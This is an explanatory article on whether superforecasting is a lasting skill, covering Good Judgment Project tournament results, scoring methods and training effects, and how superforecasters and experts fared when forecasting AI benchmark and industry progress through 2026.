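# Is superforecasting a lasting skill, and does it carry over to questions about AI?

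## Who are the superforecasters, and how is their accuracy measured?

Superforecasters are people who ranked among the most accurate entrants in large forecasting tournaments, where participants assign probabilities to future events and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. The name comes from the Good Judgment Project (GJP), a research team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers of the University of Pennsylvania. GJP won a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015, and each season it gave the title to roughly the top 2% of its volunteers. Most of the questions were about politics and economics and resolved within about a year. Researchers have since asked superforecasters about very different subjects, including the pace of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) and the risks it may bring.

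### The IARPA tournament

Tetlock had already scored political experts for his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He gathered about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists, who struggled to beat even simple statistical models. The specialists weren't competing with each other, though. Tetlock had to promise them anonymity to get them to take part (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014, *Forecasting Tournaments*).

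In 2011, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, set up a forecasting contest. It backed five university-based teams, chose the questions, and let each team decide how to recruit forecasters and combine their answers. IARPA thought that beating the plain average of a crowd by 20% would be ambitious in the first year, and by 50% in the fourth. One of the teams, the Good Judgment Project (GJP), passed the fourth-year mark in its first year, according to Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*. IARPA dropped the other teams after two years, according to Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book on the project, as excerpted on the blog Slate Star Codex in *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of "Superforecasting"*.

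GJP recruited forecasters through professional societies, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) counts 2,246 people at the start of the first season. Of these, 1,593 stated probabilities directly and 653 traded in prediction markets, where people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens and the share price serves as a probability. Most participants were American, and 83% were men. They needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests, so the "ordinary" volunteers in later comparisons were already educated and unusually keen. Everyone who answered enough questions got the same payment, $150 for the first season, regardless of accuracy, but they competed for places on a leader board. Over the four years,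 thousands of volunteers made more than a million forecasts on some 500 events, according to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019).

A typical question had a deadline and an outcome that anyone could check afterwards. For example, forecasters were asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012, and whether Moody's would downgrade Greek debt by the end of November. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a "significant" outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in China, which IARPA defined as at least 20 people infected and five dead. In the first two seasons, questions stayed open for between two and 418 days, with an average of 102.

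GJP also ran experiments inside the tournament, randomly assigning its first-season volunteers to twelve conditions that differed in whether people received a short training module and whether they worked alone, in teams or in a market. At the end of the season it took the five best forecasters from each condition, 60 people in all, and put them into five elite teams of twelve. It selected a new top 2% each year after that. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) warns against reading the label as the discovery of a distinct kind of person: "Two percent of forecasters were in the top two percent." A few lucky questions may have separated someone just above the cutoff from someone just below it. And because five people came from every condition, some who were selected may have scored worse than others who were not selected from a stronger group.

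### Scoring a forecast

GJP measured error with the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasting. The score is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave the outcome and 1 if it happened or 0 if it did not. It ranges from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for one that was certain and wrong. If someone puts 60% on a president leaving office by December, and so 40% on his staying, and he leaves, the score is (0.6 − 1)² + (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. A 90% forecast would have scored 0.02 and a 50% forecast 0.50. Had the president stayed, the 90% forecast would have scored 1.62. Some publications halve this scale, so a 60% forecast that came true scores 0.16 in the 2019 chapter by Mellers and colleagues. Doubling such figures makes them comparable with the others.

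The rule is "proper", which means that forecasters can expect their best score only by stating what they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports q, her expected score is 2p(1 − q)² + 2(1 − p)q², which simplifies to 2p(1 − p) + 2(q − p)². The first term reflects the uncertainty of the event, and her report can't change it. The second is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when q equals p. Someone who believes 70% can expect a score of 0.42 by reporting 70%, 0.50 by reporting 50%, and 0.60 by reporting 100%. If the penalty were the difference between forecast and outcome, without squaring, the same person would do best to report 100%.

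Forecasters could revise their answers at any time, and GJP averaged each person's scores over days and then over questions. A single question is still weak evidence of skill. In September 2011, IARPA asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would turn lethal by the end of the year. The best forecasters started near 20%, the base rate for such events over four months, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged 1.44 on that question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. The initial 20% forecast may have been entirely reasonable, and it takes a long run of questions to distinguish poor judgment from bad luck.

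Volunteers also chose which questions to answer, so a person could get a flattering average by sticking to easy ones. GJP's researchers therefore standardised the scores within each question: they compared every forecaster with the others who had answered the same question, in units of the spread among them. A standardised score of −0.5 means half a standard deviation better than the average participant on the same material. The catch is that such a score is relative. It ranks people within a pool, but it cannot show whether the pool as a whole was any good. For that the raw scores are needed, and Mellers, Stone and colleagues found that regular volunteers averaged 0.30 over two seasons, where spreading probability evenly over the possible answers would have scored 0.53. (The figure is above 0.50 because some questions had more than two answers.)

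Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 70% of the things a well-calibrated person calls 70% likely occur. Measuring calibration shows what kind of mistake a forecaster makes, which a single Brier score does not. Volunteers who said 100% in the first fifth of the time a question was open were right only about 70% of the time, largely because they did not go back and update. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't, for example by answering 20% every time for a type of event that happens one time in five. Resolution is the ability to distinguish them, giving high probabilities to events that happen and low probabilities to those that don't. The Brier score combines calibration and resolution with a term for how unpredictable the events were to begin with.

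### Superforecasters against ordinary volunteers

In the second season, the elite teams beat every other group by a wide margin. The scores below come from the 2014 paper by Mellers and colleagues, who split forecasts by how early or late people made them while a question was open.

| Second-season group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
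| Individuals, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

On a yes-or-no question, a person would score 0.46 by putting 52% on the right answer and 0.25 by putting 65% on it. So in the first week untrained individuals did barely better than a coin flip, while superforecasters already favoured the right answer. Superforecasters were better calibrated than trained team members, and much of their lead came from better resolution. The gap persisted in later seasons. The 2019 chapter's averages for the last three years appear to be on the halved scale. Doubled, they are about 0.38 for untrained individuals, 0.27 for trained teams and 0.19 for superforecasters. Superforecasters' fine distinctions between probabilities also improved their accuracy. When researchers rounded everyone's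 forecasts to seven equal steps, average error rose by about 10% for superforecasters and by half a per cent for untrained individuals.

Tetlock told the Edge class that, by one analysis, superforecasters assigned probabilities 400 days ahead about as well as regular participants did 80 days ahead.

It is harder to say how much of this is talent. Superforecasters made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of regular teams, and they answered more questions. Frequent revision helps a good deal when the score is an average over days. It cannot easily explain the gap in the first week, when there had been little time to revise, but having elite teammates might. Superforecasters knew they had earned the title, and they shared information throughout the season with others who had earned it. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested how the top scorers would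 have done without the label, or how regular forecasters would have done with it. The table shows the accuracy of selected people in an enriched setting, which is what "superforecaster accuracy" has meant since.

### Did they beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

The best-known claim about superforecasters is that they did about 30% better than professional analysts with access to classified information. It first appeared publicly on 1 November 2013, in David Ignatius's Washington Post column *More Chatter Than Needed*. Citing an unnamed participant in the project, Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters did "about 30 percent better than the average" for analysts who could read intercepts. National Public Radio (NPR) repeated the figure, and Reason's *Crowd Intelligence* quoted it from NPR. A 2019 academic chapter by Mellers and colleagues also states that "intelligent lay people" could be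 30% more accurate than professionals, citing a study by IARPA's Seth Goldstein and co-workers.

Goldstein's study instead compared a prediction market inside the intelligence community, where analysts traded on the outcomes, with a statistical pool of forecasts from GJP's regular volunteers and superforecasters. This description comes from a clarifying post by Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two executives of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of GJP. They write that GJP's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the analysts' market over 139 questions between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014. They add that the company has no data on whether any individual superforecaster beat any individual analyst. The final results cannot have been Ignatius's source, because fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when his column came out.

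The pooling method took recent forecasts, gave more weight to people with better records, and pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 1. The reason for the push is that when several people each lean towards "yes" on different evidence, their combined evidence supports a stronger "yes" than their average. Tetlock and colleagues credited such algorithms with a 35% improvement over simple averaging, far more than they credited to recruitment, training or teamwork, but nobody applied the method to the analysts' forecasts.

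Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin (2022), of the consultancy Arb Research, focus on this in their review *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*. They point out that GJP's volunteers did about as well in their own prediction market as the analysts did in theirs, while a plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. This suggests that a good part of the 30% difference comes from how the forecasts were combined, an interpretation in which Leech and Yagudin are 85% confident. They originally wrote that superforecasters outperformed the intelligence community, but reworded the claim after a commenter objected. Good Judgment confirmed some days later that the study had no superforecaster-only pool.

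Good Judgment's executives compare superforecasters with the analysts indirectly. In the following year superforecasters had their own market, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the pooling method that had beaten the analysts. This suggests that superforecasters would have beaten the analysts too, but the comparison spans two years and two sets of questions, and the lack of a significant difference does not show that the market and the pooling method were equally accurate. It is also unclear how well the analysts' market reflected expertise. Christian Ruhl, commenting on the review, noted that analysts specialise, and that a specialist on the Horn of Africa may have been trading on the price of the rouble. The evidence still supports a more modest but surprising finding that amateurs with search engines roughly matched professionals with classified files, and did better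 when a good algorithm combined their answers.

Leech and Yagudin found little other evidence on whether top forecasters beat experts in general. They were 99% confident that forecasters beat the public and 95% confident that they beat simple models. But few studies compared forecasters with experts, and in several of those the experts had aims other than accuracy or were too few for their forecasts to be pooled well. The study they thought best found forecasters and health professionals about equally accurate. An unpublished extension of that study, the only one to compare a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, gave the forecasters an advantage of about 3%.

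The tournament record raises two separate questions for anyone who wants to use superforecasters' views on AI. The first is whether people who came top in one season were skilled, and so stay near the top, or were lucky, and so fall back towards the average. GJP's researchers report that superforecasters held their accuracy from year to year. The second is whether that skill, even if it lasts, carries over to AI. A person could be reliably excellent at three-month questions about elections and debt ratings, where base rates are easy to find and feedback comes quickly, and still have no edge on a technology with few precedents and outcomes decades away. Leech and Yagudin suspected this was true of machine learning, where they thought, with 40% confidence, that expertise might bring significant returns.

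## Do the best forecasters stay the best, and does training help?

The more luck helped the top scorers on one test, the further they tend to fall back towards the average on the next. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Tetlock and Gardner's book *Superforecasting* (2015) gives two figures that bear on how far GJP's forecasters fell. Across all of them, accuracy in one year correlated at 0.65 with accuracy in the next, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, relies on both figures in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

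As a group, superforecasters seem to have kept their full lead. In *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, Mellers, Stone, Murray and colleagues (2015) report that superforecasters did not regress to the mean for two years running, over hundreds of questions. According to a reader's notes on the book at the blog Biopolitics and Bionews (2016), they improved in the second and third years. One of them, a retired computer programmer, first had a Brier score of 0.22, the fifth best among some 2,800 volunteers, and later scored 0.14 as a superforecaster, though on different questions.

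### How far should the top scorers have fallen?

A correlation of 0.65 means that people keep, on average, 65% of their distance from the mean. Someone who beat the average by two standard deviations in one year should beat it by 1.3 in the next. Psychologists who study testing write an observed score as X = T + E, where T is the person's lasting level and E is error, including luck. If T stays fixed and each year's errors are independent, the correlation between two years equals Var(T)/Var(X). Under these assumptions, about 65% of the variation in a year's scores came from lasting differences between people, and 35% from luck and temporary circumstances.

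The same correlation implies much more turnover at the top than the book reports. If scores follow a normal distribution, the cutoff for the top 2% is 2.05 standard deviations above the mean, and the people above it average about 2.4. A year later they should average about 1.6, which is below the cutoff, and only about 27% of them would make the top 2% again. Pure luck would give 2%, while the book's figure of 70% would require a correlation of about 0.95.

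Some of the gap may come from what "status" meant. According to the notes at Biopolitics and Bionews, the 30% who lost it fell out of the top 2%. But in the second season GJP had 60 superforecasters and, by the count in Mellers and colleagues' 2014 paper, 1,648 participants. If 70% of the 60 had kept their status, 42 people would have had to fit into a top 2% of about 33. Perhaps the figure is from other, larger seasons, or GJP used a looser cut-off. A looser cut-off would matter a lot, because under the same assumptions about 64% of one year's top 2% would land in the next year's top 10%.

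The 0.65 is also an average over volunteers whose interest came and went. Kokotajlo (2019), who wrote the AI Impacts page, speculates that distractions such as new jobs and babies made accuracy look less predictable than it was. If the best forecasters were also the steadiest participants, they would hold their rank better than the overall figure implies. There is also a bias in the other direction. GJP generally kept returning volunteers in the same experimental condition, such as training or working in a team, so part of the 0.65 may reflect those conditions rather than lasting ability.

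The biggest problem with the calculation is that it assumes the second test was like the first, when GJP had put the superforecasters in elite teams between the two. If the typical superforecaster should have slipped from 2.4 to 1.6 standard deviations but didn't, the new conditions and the effort that came with them would have been worth about 0.8 of a standard deviation.

### Talent or teammates?

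In GJP's experiments, ordinary volunteers forecast considerably better in teams than alone. In the first season, teams of up to 25 exchanged news and criticism on a website, while some of those working alone could see the spread of other people's forecasts. In the middle two weeks of a question's life, untrained people averaged a Brier score of 0.40 working alone, 0.39 working alone but seeing the crowd's forecasts, and 0.33 in teams. So most of the benefit in that period came from talking rather than from seeing others' forecasts. The team members had also received extra instruction in how to criticise each other constructively, which may account for some of their advantage. Kokotajlo quotes the book's figure of 23% for the average advantage of teams over individuals.

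These are effects on ordinary people, however. Knowing how selected forecasters would have done without promotion would help separate their ability from their surroundings. *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) used a method suited to that kind of problem, a regression discontinuity, which compares people just above a cut-off with people just below it. Their ability should be almost the same, so if those above the cut-off then do better, the likely cause is whatever they received for crossing it. Horowitz and colleagues found that teamwork improved accuracy beyond the effect of the quality of the people in the teams. Estimates of this kind apply to people near the cut-off and may not hold for the very best forecasters. A comparison at the cut-off for promotion also could not separate the effect of the new title from that of the new teammates.

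Horowitz and colleagues analysed team members' written conversations and found that more cooperative teams were more accurate, as were teams that reasoned explicitly in probabilities. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* adds that members of the elite teams were more likely than others to share relevant news and ask their teammates questions. In the second season, they answered an average of 95 questions each, against 61 for members of regular teams. Mellers and colleagues compared the elite teams to a "steroid injection" and, in a later article, called superforecasters "partly discovered and partly created". That seems right, but nobody has a good estimate of how large each part is.

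Most public evidence on superforecasters' accuracy since the tournament ended comes from Good Judgment Inc., which sells their forecasts. In *Superforecasters*, a white paper for the company, Karvetski (2021) compared superforecasters with users of Good Judgment Open, a website where anyone can make forecasts, on 108 questions the company had posted to both groups over six years. He compared only forecasts made on the same question on the same day, which removes the advantage of updating late. Superforecasters had an average error score of 0.166, which was 35.9% lower than the website users' 0.259. When he combined each group's forecasts, the difference shrank to 25.1%.

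This is a company's analysis of its own product, and the comparison group was weak. The 14,179 website users answered fewer than three of the questions each, while the 219 superforecasters averaged 25. Many of the website's users were probably trying it out. The superforecasters included people the company had identified after the tournament, so the figures don't follow a fixed set of individuals. They do show that a pool of forecasters chosen for past accuracy, and renewed from time to time, stayed well ahead of casual participants on mostly political, economic and pandemic questions. The white paper doesn't establish how many of the original superforecasters would still make the top 2%.

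### Which forecasters will be accurate next time?

Anyone who wants to hire good forecasters needs to pick them before the outcomes are known. In their 2015 paper on intelligence analysis, Mellers and colleagues used GJP data to build a model that combined test scores, working conditions and behaviour. Its multiple correlation with accuracy was 0.64, about as high as the correlation between one year and the next. But the behaviour included how long people deliberated and how often they updated during the tournament, which nobody knows beforehand.

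Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, tested this more directly with two seasons of the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a later IARPA tournament that began in 2017. The tournament assigned forecasters at random to three research groups, so no group could win by recruiting better people, and each had to find its good forecasters quickly. Among the psychological measures taken in advance, intelligence consistently predicted accuracy. These measures were useful while forecasters had little track record, but past accuracy became the stronger predictor as questions resolved. This result held up on data that the researchers had kept out of the analysis.

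How a forecaster's record is scored also affects how well it predicts later accuracy. Himmelstein and colleagues borrowed a method from educational testing that treats some questions as better measures of skill than others. In its simplest form, the probability that a person of ability θ answers a question correctly is 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where b is the question's difficulty and a measures how sharply it separates people whose ability is near b. An easy question that everyone gets right does little to distinguish forecasters by skill. They adapted the model to probability forecasts and accounted for forecasting getting easier as the deadline approaches. The adapted model predicted later accuracy better than simpler averages did.

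Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, reviewed more than 40 measures from over 20 papers and sorted them into five groups, ranked roughly by how closely they track skill. Past accuracy ranks first, and closeness to the consensus of other forecasters, which researchers can measure before any question resolves, ranks second. Behaviour such as frequent updating is third, psychological tests are fourth, and subject expertise, which includes knowledge tests, CVs and people's ratings of their own knowledge, is last. The ranking comes mostly from tournaments with broad political and economic questions, where few people could be expert in everything, so it may not hold for a narrow technical field.

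The book also makes the bolder claim that commitment to self-improvement, or "perpetual beta", predicts who becomes a superforecaster about three times as well as intelligence does. Kokotajlo looked for the data behind this claim but could not find it, or an explanation of how Tetlock had measured this commitment.

### What an hour of training changes

The evidence on training is stronger than the evidence on talent, because GJP assigned training at random. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports on all four years. At the start of each season, some volunteers took an online module lasting less than an hour and others received no training. The module taught them to begin with how often similar events had happened before, average different estimates, use statistical models where available, and watch for common biases. In the first year GJP also tried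 a separate module on thinking through scenarios, similar to training that intelligence analysts already received. It merged the two in the second year, and in the third added advice on political reasoning, for example about powerful actors and how institutions work. The scores below are for people working alone.

| Season | Untrained | Trained | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10–11% |
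| Second | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| Third | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| Fourth | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

Chang and colleagues put the gain from training at 6 to 11%, although their own figure for the second season is 12%. The groups had roughly 100 to 200 people each, and the differences were statistically significant every year. Trained forecasters were more accurate at both the start and end of a season, so the benefit did not fade within months. However, the analysis left out anyone who answered 30 questions or fewer, so if training changed who kept going, the two groups may no longer have been fully comparable.

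Training may have helped simply by making people try harder. In the first season trained volunteers made 1.58 forecasts per question and untrained ones 1.35. In the third season the figures were 4.27 and 1.90. Chang and colleagues estimated that this extra updating accounted for about 0.02 of the first season's total difference of about 0.12 on the standardised scale, so most of the gain seems to have come from something else.

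Which lesson helped is less certain. In the fourth season, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which principles they had used. Forecasts that cited comparison classes, meaning how often similar events had happened, had the best average score, 0.17, and the next best principles were at 0.26. The political advice had no detectable association with accuracy. But forecasters chose when to tick a box, and they would naturally cite comparison classes on questions that had good ones, which may have been easier questions. Forecasts that cited post-mortem analysis scored 1.04, which clearly shows the same problem, since people tend to write post-mortems after getting something badly wrong.

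Volunteers who returned for another season were not significantly more accurate than newcomers, whether or not they had training. Chang and colleagues found that practice helped in some seasons, but they defined practice as the number of forecasts a person made per question, which is closer to diligence than to learning over the years. These findings give less support than one might expect to Tetlock's comparison of forecasting to riding a bicycle, which one learns by doing.

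Training helped less than teamwork, at least in the first season. In the middle two weeks of a question, training in probability lowered the error of people working alone from 0.40 to 0.36, or by 10%. Putting untrained people in teams lowered it by about 18%, and doing both lowered it by 25%. In the second season, superforecasters' error in the middle two weeks was about a third lower than that of trained teams, but this gap combines the effects of selection, elite teammates and effort.

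Even so, a 10% improvement is large compared with the differences between people. In Chang and colleagues' standardised scores, the effect of training was roughly 0.3 to 0.6 of the spread among forecasters, depending on the season. If an hour of reading can improve scores that much, a year in an elite team could well improve them by the 0.8 of the spread needed to cancel out regression to the mean. Superforecasters' unbroken record is therefore compatible with a good deal of luck in their selection.

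One effect of training was to reduce overconfidence. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) examined 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people over three years. Forecasters overall were too confident by about 3 percentage points, and an hour of training halved overconfidence over the following year. Forecasters who were trained and worked in teams were overconfident by 1 point.

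Satopää, Salikhov, Tetlock and Mellers (2021) used a statistical model that splits forecasting error into bias, information and noise. Bias is a consistent lean in one direction, such as overrating the chance of change. Information is how well a forecaster picks up real signals about what will happen. Noise is scatter in judgment that is unrelated to the outcome. They found that training, teamwork and selecting top forecasters all worked partly by reducing noise. Karvetski's later data fit this, since superforecasters answering the same question on the same day differed from each other less than half as much as the website's users did. But this agreement doesn't prove low noise, because people who share a forum and read each other's arguments also tend to agree when they are wrong.

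### How general is the skill?

Within geopolitics, people who were good at one sort of question tended to be good at others. Mellers and colleagues sorted the tournament's questions by region (the eurozone, Latin America, China and so on), by answer format, and by whether they stayed open for a short, medium or long time. They scored each person separately in every category. The scores were all positively correlated, and in each of the three sortings a single underlying factor accounted for a large share of the variation. That factor may reflect diligence as well as judgment, since someone who checks the news every morning and updates their forecasts promptly will do better on every region and format.

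Laboratory tasks avoid that difficulty, because there is no news to check. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) reports two online surveys of superforecasters, regular forecasters and undergraduates. The first had 173 superforecasters, 75 regular forecasters and 92 undergraduates. In one task, people had to decide whether a Red or a Blue team had sent an intercepted message that used a certain cipher and a low frequency. They could look at two of four data logs, each showing how often one team used one of these features. It is more useful to check the same feature for both teams, because a cipher that Red uses 80% of the time points to Red only if Blue uses it less often. People often check both features for one team instead. Other tasks tested whether people wanted medical tests that could not change the treatment, whether they updated probabilities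 correctly, and whether they interpreted words such as "likely" consistently.

Superforecasters did at least as well as the other groups on every standard that Mellers and colleagues tested. The researchers had predicted this, but the prediction was easy to satisfy because a tie counted in its favour. The regular forecasters in the comparison had worked alone and had no training in probability, whereas superforecasters had spent time in elite teams. The superforecasters' advantage could be as much a result of that experience as the reason they were selected. Also, fewer than half of the regular forecasters who received the first survey answered it, compared with 69% of superforecasters.

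Neither line of evidence tests forecasts about AI. Sorting questions by region can show that people who are accurate about China also tend to be accurate about Latin America, but not that they are accurate about machine learning. The laboratory problems either had answers that followed from probability theory or tested only whether answers were consistent. The second survey mentioned an HIV vaccine by 2030 and private trips to the moon by 2040, but only to see what numbers people attached to a phrase such as "doubtful" in those sentences. AI Impacts acknowledges that results from geopolitics may not extend to technological progress. Kokotajlo still thinks the habits of good forecasters look like general skills for finding the truth, and he may be right. But the habit with the best evidence is starting from how often similar things have happened, and he allows that this may be useless for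 some questions about advanced AI.

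## How well have superforecasters predicted AI progress?

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, opened a contest to predict the best scores that AI systems would reach on four benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. On MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions, the best score at the time was 6.9%. Forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by 30 June 2022, but it reached 50.3% (Steinhardt 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*). On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level, they expected 57% and the best system scored 68%. They had considered scores that high very unlikely on both benchmarks. They also somewhat underestimated progress on video, but overestimated progress at classifying images altered to fool the system.

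Steinhardt later called these people superforecasters, but they came from Hypermind, not from GJP's pool. Hypermind is a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy, and it had a contract for AI forecasts worth $147,180, according to Open Philanthropy's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting*. The forecasters probably varied in skill. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who follows AI closely, missed badly on two questions and still came 70th out of 146, as he recounts in *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020-2022*. Hypermind's website also limited how wide a range people could enter. Steinhardt separately paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and an interest in AI, to predict MATH scores with a tool that had no such limit, and the 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's range for 2026. The website's limit therefore can't explain the whole miss.

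A year later, people who followed the field made more accurate forecasts. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) found that his forecasts and those of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, were close to the June 2023 scores, while Hypermind's range for MMLU was again far too low.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Superforecasters in the stricter sense took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Tetlock is the institute's chief scientist. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters. The rest were experts, most of whom studied AI, pandemics, nuclear war or other dangers at universities, research labs and think tanks.

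*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the tournament worked. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and everyone debated again and submitted new individual forecasts. The tournament had four stages, and forecasts closed on 31 October. The Forecasting Research Institute designed the incentives to reward accuracy and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. Any gap between superforecasters and experts at the end therefore remained after months in which each group could read the other's reasons.

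Most of the tournament concerned risks over the rest of the century, but 38 of its 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. Those 38 covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The table, based on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long texts.

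| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The olympiad result can be scored as a yes-or-no question using the GJP tournament's method, in which the worst possible score is 2. Superforecasters gave the result a 2.3% chance, for a score of 2 × (1 − 0.023)² = 1.91. Experts gave it an 8.6% chance, for a score of 2 × (1 − 0.086)² = 1.67. The experts did better, but both scores are close to the worst possible, and anyone who planned around either forecast would have been unprepared for the event.

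The superforecasters did poorly partly because they were behind on the news. In the first stage, they gave a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%. Around the time the forecasts were due, a Google model called Minerva raised the record from 7% to 50%. Steinhardt took the first-stage forecast as a sign of poor intuitions about the field, but allowed that some people may have run out of time and that experts may simply have heard about Minerva sooner. A few participants knew about results that weren't yet public. One of them commented on Steinhardt's post that they had skipped the MMLU question because they learned GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

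Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters, including superforecasters, did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. The Forecasting Research Institute found weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

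The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly. Sensible forecasters also tend to score about the same on such questions, so equal accuracy over the whole set doesn't rule out a real expert advantage on the few questions where something surprising happened.

### Did superforecasters expect too little change?

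On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake and expected too much progress, though the superforecasters were closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and experts 600,000.

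So superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both fields, which hurt their accuracy in AI and helped it in climate technology. A general tendency to expect slow change would produce this pattern. They could easily have picked up that habit in geopolitics, where most of the coups, wars and resignations that people ask about do not happen before the deadline. If this explains the results, neither set of questions shows much about how well superforecasters understood the subject.

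The lean toward expecting little change can't have been very strong, though, since someone who really assumed that would not have predicted 32 times as much carbon capture as there was. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* offers more evidence by comparing the tournament's forecasts with estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Superforecasters expected spending on AI training to grow by about 6 to 11% a year and experts by about 6 to 20%, while Epoch's range was 34 to 91%. For improvements in algorithms, the superforecasters' range works out at 23 to 58% a year, and Epoch's starts at 62%. The superforecasters seem to have expected slow change, and the experts in that comparison, many of whom did not work on AI, largely agreed.

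But the superforecasters also put current spending at $35 million, when both the experts and Epoch put it at $60 million. That is a mistake about the present, like the one about Minerva. Reading can correct such a mistake fairly quickly, whereas a habit of expecting little change might persist however much someone reads. Later forecasts give some idea of which problem the superforecasters had.

### Forecasts from the expert panel since 2025

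In June 2025 the same institute began a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe its design in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Its 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters earned the title in the IARPA tournament, and the rest through later results on Good Judgment Open. For many questions, panellists give the values they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. In the first three surveys superforecasters and experts mostly agreed, and where they didn't, experts tended to expect more progress.

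Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel, compared several of the short-term forecasts with events in October 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) is the main source for the outcomes below. The FrontierMath benchmark consists of problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days, and LiveCodeBench Pro consists of difficult programming problems. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, where length is the time a human expert needs.

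| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Experts 75% and the public 50%, by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, hard problems | Experts 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR task length at 80% success | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3, by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
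| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| US work assisted by generative AI | Most forecasters 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

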